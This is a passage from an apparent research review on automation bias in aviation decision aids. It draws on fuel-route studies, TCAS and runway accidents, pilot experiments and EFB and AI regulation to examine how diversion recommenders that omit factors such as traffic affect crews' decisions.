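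*Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) found the effect in the fuel consumption of one major airline's flights over five months. The airline's software predicted how much fuel each chosen route would save compared with the FAA's preferred route, but did not allow for controllers rerouting a flight to avoid congestion. The study grouped the flights by origin, destination, departure time and aircraft type. In 94 of the 267 groups with at least 20 flights each, the flights routinely burned more fuel than predicted. Chance alone would produce about 13 such groups at the study's 5 percent threshold.

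In about a fifth of the 94 groups, the extra fuel consumption was greater than the saving the software had predicted. For example, the software predicted that one flight from Dallas to Orange County, California, would save an average of 759 pounds of fuel. The flight burned 1,013 pounds more than predicted, a net loss of 254 pounds of fuel.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the software might have been inaccurate for reasons other than congestion. To check, they had students track 189 flights from Los Angeles to Dallas in the summer of 1996. Many had filed a northern route, but controllers moved some of them to the FAA's preferred southern route when the airspace northwest of Dallas was about to become too busy. This happened to 30 of the 45 northern-route flights due to arrive in the midday rush. On average, they used slightly more fuel than the software had predicted for the southern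 route, instead of saving about 4 percent.

The software left out congestion, which mattered here. Dispatchers could have known about congestion on routes where bottlenecks recurred, but they had no good way to foresee a bottleneck on a particular day. One dispatcher said controllers kept flights from Washington to Cincinnati at low altitudes "all the time". The fourth part of the test is probably not met, because dispatchers without the software would have had no better information, and traffic managers had previously done most of this work for them.

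Even a dispatcher who knew about the problem could reasonably have filed the northern route to Dallas. Suppose that a flight has a one-in-three chance of staying on that route and saving 4 percent of its fuel, and a two-in-three chance of a reroute that costs it an extra 0.35 percent. On average it saves

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.35 \approx 1.1 \text{ percent}$$

This rough estimate uses the midday flight figures and assumes that the flights that kept to the northern route saved as much as the software predicted. It shows why a disappointing result does not prove that the dispatcher overlooked something.

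The program also offers some evidence that people can create congestion by following the same sensible advice. Aviation Today quotes a controller from a 1996 study of the program, who said that airlines flying to Chicago's O'Hare Airport all took advantage of a strong jet stream. The controller estimated that 75 percent of arrivals then came in through the same corner of the airspace. The efficient routes became less efficient when every airline chose them.

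### A crew that went against the aid

In the mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, one crew did the opposite of what its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, advised. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude. The controller told the passenger jet to descend. Moments later, TCAS instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend. Both crews descended, the Russian crew following the controller and the cargo crew following TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

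The Russian crew had an instruction from the controller, which TCAS did not take into account. But the controller could not see the advice that the TCAS systems on the two aircraft had coordinated. The crew was therefore wrong to give the controller's instruction more weight than the TCAS advice. German investigators did not attribute this to the crew alone, and also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

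The accident does not show that crews should always follow a decision aid. TCAS works within seconds and coordinates directly with the other aircraft, while a diversion recommender may have no data on where other aircraft are going. But even when a crew has information its aid lacks, it still has to consider what information the aid might be using that the crew doesn't have.

### What the crew would have done without the aid

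Investigators can often reconstruct a crew's actions to the second, but not what the crew would have done without the software. After the Midway accident, the NTSB concluded only that the pilots "may have elected to divert" if they had known the assumptions behind the stopping margins. It could be more definite about what would have happened if Southwest had used the braking data that Boeing recommended. The laptop would then have shown the aircraft stopping 260 feet beyond the runway even with fair braking, and a rule would have required the crew to divert.

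Neither conclusion addresses what the crew would have done without the laptop. That might have depended on what they used instead. They might have asked the dispatcher for the figures or used paper tables, which normally state their assumptions in notes but take longer to read and require pilots to make adjustments themselves.

Comparing the crew of Flight 1248 with the Southwest crews that landed at Midway shortly before them does not show what the laptop contributed, because all of them had the same laptop and training. The three earlier aircraft were the same model and landed in similar winds, after reports that included poor braking. The NTSB thought these landings probably influenced the accident crew.

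People also overlook important factors when no software has recommended anything. Smith and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami whose dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and suggested a route down Florida's east coast. The captain agreed, but a controller later sent the aircraft back towards the west coast because the east coast route was too busy. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu add in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* that the controller had no access to the data that would have revealed the weather problem.

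The captain did not tell the dispatcher about the change until the storms had closed Miami and the aircraft was in a holding pattern. By then the aircraft was running low on fuel, and the alternates it could otherwise have used were closed by storms or on the far side of them. The crew flew through the line of storms, in very heavy turbulence, and landed at Miami. The dispatcher, who was watching about 30 other flights, had thought the problem was solved. If a tablet had recommended the western route, an investigator might easily have blamed it for this oversight, which people made without a tablet.

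Cockpit recordings preserve what the pilots said, so the NTSB could confirm that the Midway crew had discussed the small stopping margin. But if a crew never mentions traffic at an alternate airport, investigators cannot tell from the recording whether the pilots forgot about it or thought it would not be a problem.

### How hindsight distorts the judgement

People who know how an event ended tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. A crew has to decide which of many possible problems deserve its attention. People looking back after an accident know which problem mattered, so the check that would have revealed it seems obvious to them.

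In its findings on the Cali accident, Aeronautica Civil faulted the crew for continuing the approach despite "numerous cues" that they should stop. The pilots had voiced doubts themselves, but the cues came while they were descending, looking for a beacon and trying to work out where they were. Aeronautica Civil also acknowledged that pilots who have lost track of their situation cannot be expected to realise it.

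The airline had also taught its pilots about a 1992 accident near Kathmandu, in which another crew kept working with its flight management system while flying towards a mountain. More than 95 percent of the airline's pilots had taken the course, probably including the two on Flight 965. The resemblance is easy to see when reading about both accidents, but the crew had to recognise it during their own flight.

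The NTSB calculated that the aircraft at Midway would have stopped on the runway if the pilots had used maximum reverse thrust promptly and kept it on. They would still have made the same risky decision to land, with the same misunderstanding of the laptop, but there would probably have been no investigation.

Looking only at accidents can also make an ordinary habit seem like a cause. Suppose 90 percent of crews accept a recommended airport without asking about traffic, and asking makes no difference to the outcome. Investigators would still find that about 90 percent of the crews that had accidents had not asked. To learn whether asking helps, they would need to know how often crews ask when nothing goes wrong.

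### Collections of reports

Wider reviews depend less on the details of a single accident. A working group sponsored by the FAA examined how pilots use flight path management systems, drawing on accident and incident reports, voluntary pilot reports, and observations of normal airline flights. It concluded in 2013 that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. This supports a general concern about overreliance, but leaving on an autopilot that is flying incorrectly is a different problem from accepting a sound calculation that omits traffic. Counting both as "overreliance" would not show how common the second problem is.

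This kind of omission is especially likely to be missing from voluntary reports. Pilots in the United States can report incidents confidentially to a system run by NASA, but only if they notice that something went wrong. A crew that never thinks about traffic and lands without delay has nothing to report. If the crew has to wait and runs low on fuel, it will probably report the fuel problem but may not mention the recommendation that led to it. The number of such reports also depends on how willing pilots are to file them, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs.

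The fuel records from the National Route Program covered successful flights as well as disappointing ones, so Smith and colleagues could see how often the software's predictions went wrong without waiting for an accident. A comparable record of diversions would have to include uneventful ones and note whether the crew had seen a recommendation, what they asked before deciding, and how long they then waited to land.

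## Remedies for crews and systems, and what regulators require

A remedy for crews that overlook traffic at Hanover has to remind them of it, or at least keep the aid from drawing their attention away from it. Most experiments have instead tested whether people will check automated advice against an instrument that contradicts it.

### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka tried four measures in her follow-up experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight of them worked alone and the rest in pairs, with the same gauges, map and automated monitor as in her first experiment. She told some crews that they could verify the monitor's instructions and told others that they must. She told a third group that they must verify, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. The monitor gave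 six false instructions and failed to announce six events.

Crews told only that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 false instructions. Crews ordered to verify followed 3.31, which was not significantly better, and crews taught about the errors followed 2.59. Explaining the problem therefore worked better than ordering people to check, although the crews taught about the errors still followed 43 percent of the false instructions. The prompt and the second person made no significant difference.

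None of the four measures reduced omission errors. The training told students to watch the gauges and map even when the monitor announced nothing. This is closer to what a pilot needs at Hanover than advice to check an instruction, but it had no measurable effect, even though the students knew where to look.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the second person. It had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of one missed event out of six, judging by the spread of scores that Skitka reports.

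Skitka says automation bias also persisted among pilots in a companion experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center. All of the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the experiment shows that two pilots can make these errors together, but not whether one pilot alone would make more.

An airline could get more from the second pilot by at first showing the recommendation to only one of the two. Based on the counts from the Hamburg study, if both pilots see it but think independently, both would miss traffic in 56 percent of crews (0.75 × 0.75). If only one sees it, the figure falls to 28 percent (0.75 × 0.375). This method requires two pilots, but Paul and colleagues built their airport ranking for a project on flying airliners with a single pilot, a concept that regulators had not yet certified for large aircraft in 2025.

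Training could also teach crews to associate an event with a factor the system does not model, instead of telling them to verify recommendations. For example, an instructor could close the destination in the simulator, let the usual alternate fill up, and teach crews to ask about traffic whenever a destination closes. A closure should then remind them to consider traffic. This training would not prepare crews for a factor the instructor had not thought of.

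### More explanation can mean less checking

Designers often try to help users judge a recommendation by showing how the software reached it. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested this with 12 airline pilots and the NASA diversion planner that Brandt and colleagues also studied. The pilots acted as ground operators who had to divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios. The planner's main factors included weather, runway, wind, terrain and the number of people living under the approach path, but not traffic.

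The plainest version showed pilots a recommended airport and basic facts about it. A second version added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and a third also gave reasons. Pilots trusted the plainest version least and the third most. But they checked the weather broadcast or approach chart behind a recommendation 62 to 65 percent of the time with the plainest version, and only 28 to 44 percent with the other two.

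They also looked at other airports less often, but only when the planner rated its recommendation as low-risk:

| What the display showed | Looked at other airports, low-risk recommendation | Looked at other airports, high-risk recommendation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| Recommendation and chance of success | 38% | 76% |
| Recommendation, chance of success and reasons | 37% | 78% |

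Almost all of the effect came from the percentage rather than the reasons. Pilots were not necessarily wrong to check less, because the planner's first choice was always the best available by its own estimate, so a check in this experiment could rarely have led to a better airport. The same habit could do harm at Hanover, where the number would have looked just as reassuring. The display gave the chance of landing "under current conditions", and a pilot could easily assume that those conditions included traffic.

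Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots also agreed with the planner more often as it explained more, but their test found no significant effect on agreement, which was high in every version. The evidence that explanation changed how pilots checked its recommendations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed where they sent the aircraft.

More detailed explanations do not always raise trust, either. In an A320 simulator, Ternus had 18 pilots use a system that monitored conditions along the route and at airports, and gave one group more explanation than the other. The two groups' trust did not differ significantly, except that in the second session the group with more detail felt better informed about how far to trust the system.

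### Wrong advice about icing

Experiments on icing show how much harm wrong advice can do. The right response depends on where the ice has formed, because wing and tailplane stalls require largely opposite control inputs. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared a status display, which showed pilots where the ice was, with a command display, which showed them how to respond.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose icing project included the experiment, report some of the results. Each of 27 commercial pilots flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator with one of the displays or with neither. The information was right 70 percent of the time. Pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without a display, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. It is unclear whether these figures combine the two displays.

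Accurate information thus prevented about 12 stalls in every 100 cases, and inaccurate information caused about 59. If $f$ is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, it breaks even when

$$12(1-f) = 59f$$

This gives an $f$ of about 17 percent. With an aid that is wrong 30 percent of the time, pilots would stall in about 39 percent of cases, more often than with no aid. The calculation assumes that pilots would rely on an aid to the same extent regardless of its accuracy.

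Wrong information did the most harm with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that a command display may still be better when the pilot has to react at once.

A table of airports with warnings resembles a status display, and a ranking resembles a command display. Crews with an hour to decide, like those bound for Hamburg, have time to use the table. Like the ranking, the table would omit traffic, but it would not recommend Hanover.

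### Can an aid show confidence about a missing factor?

In the later icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence not only stalled less often but also estimated its accuracy more precisely. A diversion aid without traffic data, however, can at best calculate the chance that Hanover is suitable provided that traffic is no problem. Call this chance $c$, and let $t$ be the chance that traffic really is no problem. The chance that Hanover is suitable is then

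$$P(\text{suitable}) = c \times t$$

If $c$ is 98 percent and $t$ drops to 50 percent after Hamburg closes, Hanover has a 49 percent chance of being suitable, but the tablet still displays 98 percent.

A factor that a system does not model sometimes affects the data it does have. During flight tests for the icing project, one measure of how the aircraft's lift responded fell further than the engineers expected from ice. Bragg and colleagues attributed the extra drop to turbulence, which their calculation did not model and which made it fit the measurements poorly. Software could treat such a poor fit as a sign that something is wrong. Twenty aircraft turning towards Hanover would not show up in this way, because they change neither the runway length nor the weather there.

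An airline could also record how past recommendations turned out and sort them by the cause of the diversion. If the recommended airport had proved suitable in 10 of 20 closures, the aid could display that record without any data on traffic. The estimate would be rough, since 10 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. But even a rate of 73 percent should make a crew look further, although the record would not show them what to look for.

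### Designs that leave room for the pilot's judgement

Not all pilots want a design that makes them do more of the thinking. In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, seven of eight pilots said that the greatest benefit of an aid would be having the relevant information ready, and seven liked the ranked list. Five preferred the mock-up with the ranking overall, partly because its screen was less cluttered, and two preferred the one with warnings. Five would have liked a combination. The pilots had only watched a demonstration over a video call, so their preferences are weak evidence of which design would help them decide well.

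Five of the eight pilots liked continuous support because it let them plan ahead. Four thought that regular use would help pilots get to know the system. One pilot, who had flown only four or five diversions in twelve years, doubted that pilots would be open to a system they saw only during diversions. Planning ahead helps less with traffic, because the rush to Hanover starts only when Hamburg closes. A pilot who has followed Hanover and Berlin for an hour knows both airports better, but has had no reason to expect either to fill up. In the simulator, continuous support was not clearly better than recommendations.

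#### Advice after the pilot's own choice

An aid could withhold its ranking until the crew has entered its choice of airport and the reasons for it. Five of the eight pilots said they would decide first anyway. One wanted to use the system "as a mirror", to confirm the crew's thinking or point out something the crew had missed. This order fits FOR-DEC, since the ranking could appear during the pause before the decision.

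Having pilots enter their own choice and reasons before they see the system's ranking is the most direct remedy for backward reasoning, because they have no recommendation to start from. They should then consider traffic about as often as pilots without an aid do. That limits the benefit, since three of the eight pilots without AI in the Hamburg study did not cite traffic. Pilots may also abandon a good choice once they see the ranking, as some of the pathologists did when an AI contradicted their earlier judgement. A crew with smoke in the cabin also has no time to type in its reasons.

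#### Several contrasting options

Offering several options might keep pilots from settling on the first one. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, showed six airline pilots mock-ups of an assistant that proposed new routes for a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather. One version proposed three routes, another proposed two, and a third proposed a single route when the threat was minor. Pilots decided faster with the single route than when they had a choice. Hentati and colleagues suspect that pilots may have accepted the single route because it was there. This is an observation of six people rather than a measured effect.

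Showing pilots more options helps them notice a factor the system does not model only if the options differ in that factor. The assistant scored its routes on passenger comfort, airline profit and the pilot's mental effort. It showed safety as a grey bar fixed at 100 percent, to indicate that every option met the safety requirements, including the legal minimum of fuel. Pilots have little reason to ask what might be unsafe about an option when the screen shows it as completely safe. The aid in the Hamburg study also marked up to three airports, and six of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations still chose Hanover.

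It would be better if the aid offered options that could go wrong in different ways. For a flight to Hamburg, it could show the usual alternate next to an airport that few Hamburg flights use, and label each accordingly. The labels could remind the pilot that other flights may also divert to the usual alternate, even though the aid has no live traffic data. The aid's designers would still have to foresee that this difference matters.

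#### Editable criteria and a blank column

In one of Zhang and colleagues' mock-ups, pilots chose and ordered the criteria before any airports appeared. Four of the eight pilots liked this control, and three found the step too complicated. To save time, the software suggested criteria that suited the type of emergency, but this means pilots start from the software's list instead of their own.

Some evidence suggests that giving pilots control over an aid improves their choices among the factors it lists. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues let airline pilots use a dial to re-sort possible landing sites. Pilots chose better sites in most of the cases tested. They took longer on average, but were faster in unfamiliar emergencies. Watts and colleagues judged the choices by one experienced pilot's opinion, and the aid's scores also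 came from an expert's opinion, so part of the improvement may be agreement between the two opinions.

Control can also make people more confident in their choices. In the study by Brandt and colleagues, the six participants rated their confidence in their own diversions at 7.8 out of 9 when they could see and change the weights and had other added features, and at 6.3 without these features. The ratings don't measure whether the participants chose well or overlooked anything.

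A blank column, which one pilot in the Hamburg study suggested, at least shows that the table may be incomplete. It works as a reminder only if the pilot stops to ask what belongs in it. If it counts towards the score, its weight matters too. In the earlier example, airport A led airport B by 0.87 to 0.75 on the original three criteria. Let $w$ be the weight of the pilot's own factor and $d$ the number of points by which B beats A on it. B then overtakes A only if

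$$w \, d > 0.12(1-w)$$

If traffic has a weight of 0.25, B must lead A by more than 0.36 on traffic to be recommended. With a weight of 0.10, it would need a lead of more than 1.08, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The aid would then still recommend A even if a pilot entered the worst possible traffic there. Pilots need to be able to set the weight or rule out an airport. Five of the eight interviewed pilots asked for a way to hide airports they did not want.

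#### A list of what the aid leaves out

The most direct way to remind pilots of a missing factor is to name it on the screen. A specific list might work better than the general warning in the Hamburg study, but a list of 40 factors shown on every flight would probably become as easy to ignore as Skitka's "Verify".

The aid could instead display one line that depends on the event. When the crew enters that the destination has closed, the screen could show "Traffic at alternates not considered". For a medical diversion, it could list the medical information the aid lacks. This design needs no traffic data, but the designer must know about the gap and which events make it important, so it cannot help with gaps the designer does not know about. Of the designs compared here, it has the best chance of making a pilot think of traffic at the right moment, although nobody appears to have tested it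 in a diversion.

### Adding the missing factor

If designers know that traffic matters, the obvious remedy is to include it in the system. Niermann and colleagues did this in their airport assistant, so a crew that sees a long expected wait at Hanover does not have to remember to consider traffic there. Where reliable data exist, including a factor is better than reminding crews to consider it.

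Like any live count, this one leaves out crews that are still deciding. If the aid updates its count every ten minutes, all the crews that decide between two updates see the same free space at Hanover and may go there. After the update, the tablets show Hanover as full and recommend Berlin to the next group of flights, so Berlin may then fill up too. Avoiding this requires either a forecast of what other crews will do or a shared system in which a crew reserves a landing slot when it chooses an airport.

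Adding a traffic column to the aid also changes what a blank cell means, because a crew may now reasonably take it as a sign that there is no traffic problem. If the data feed then fails or lags, the crew can make an omission error in the strict sense, missing a problem because the aid did not warn of it.

Other factors will still be missing. Thirteen of the 14 pilots who tried the prototype by Paul and colleagues said its filter for airports used by the airline did not cover the airline's needs. Their suggestions included maintenance, medical care, ground handling for the aircraft type, and a second independent runway in case the first closed without warning. Five also wanted the map to show terrain. Each addition takes up screen space, and all eight pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues talked about how to reduce clutter.

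A fuller table may also make pilots less likely to consider factors it leaves out. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2 percent of recommendations are bad because of missing factors, and crews catch 60 percent of the bad ones. Crews then follow bad advice in 0.8 percent of diversions. Adding traffic to the table halves the share of bad recommendations to 1 percent, but if crews now catch only 20 percent of them, the rate is still 0.8 percent. Nobody knows how much checking would fall, but because the drop could cancel the benefit, a trial of a new factor should include a scenario in which some other factor is missing.

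### What regulators require

A diversion recommender on a tablet comes under the rules for electronic flight bags. European rules distinguish between type A applications, whose malfunction or misuse has no effect on safety, and type B applications, where the effect is minor at most. An airline needs approval to use a type B application and has to assess the risks, evaluate the display against human-factors principles, and set up procedures and training. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for American airlines uses the same two types.

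This classification suits broken software better than incomplete software. An aid that ranks Hanover first because it has no traffic data has not malfunctioned, and it is debatable whether a crew that follows its recommendation is misusing it. An airline can still consider the problem in its risk assessment by asking which events would make a missing factor important, but a general duty to assess risks does not guarantee that anyone will ask this question.

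Systems built into the aircraft face stricter certification. Section 25.1302 of both the American and the European standards for large aircraft requires equipment used by the crew to help them, as far as practicable, manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make with it. After the Hamburg study, a manufacturer would find it hard to deny that overlooking traffic is such an error. The section does not apply to an app on a portable tablet.

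The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also published guidance on AI. As Hentati and colleagues explain, it separates systems that support a person's decision (level 1B) from those that carry out tasks on request (2A) and those that can take the initiative and negotiate (2B). A program that recommends an airport and leaves the choice to the crew fits level 1B. The guidance is not binding, but researchers already use it, and Ternus based some of her questions about trust on it. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover human factors as well as technical assurance but create no duties unless the agency adopts them. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan rather than a regulation. One of its principles is to treat AI as a tool and leave responsibility with people.

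Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, such awareness reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's limitations. If those instructions are as general as the warning in the Hamburg study, many pilots will probably still forget to consider traffic.

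These duties do not apply directly to airliners, because the Act leaves civil aviation to aviation law. The European Commission must take the duties into account when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component, but an advisory app on a tablet may not count as one.

Some diversion recommenders may not count as AI under the Act, whose definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The aid in the Hamburg study, for example, was a scoring formula that researchers had tuned by hand. For an aid like that, approval as an electronic flight bag application matters more than any rule on AI, because that approval applies however the software produces its ranking.
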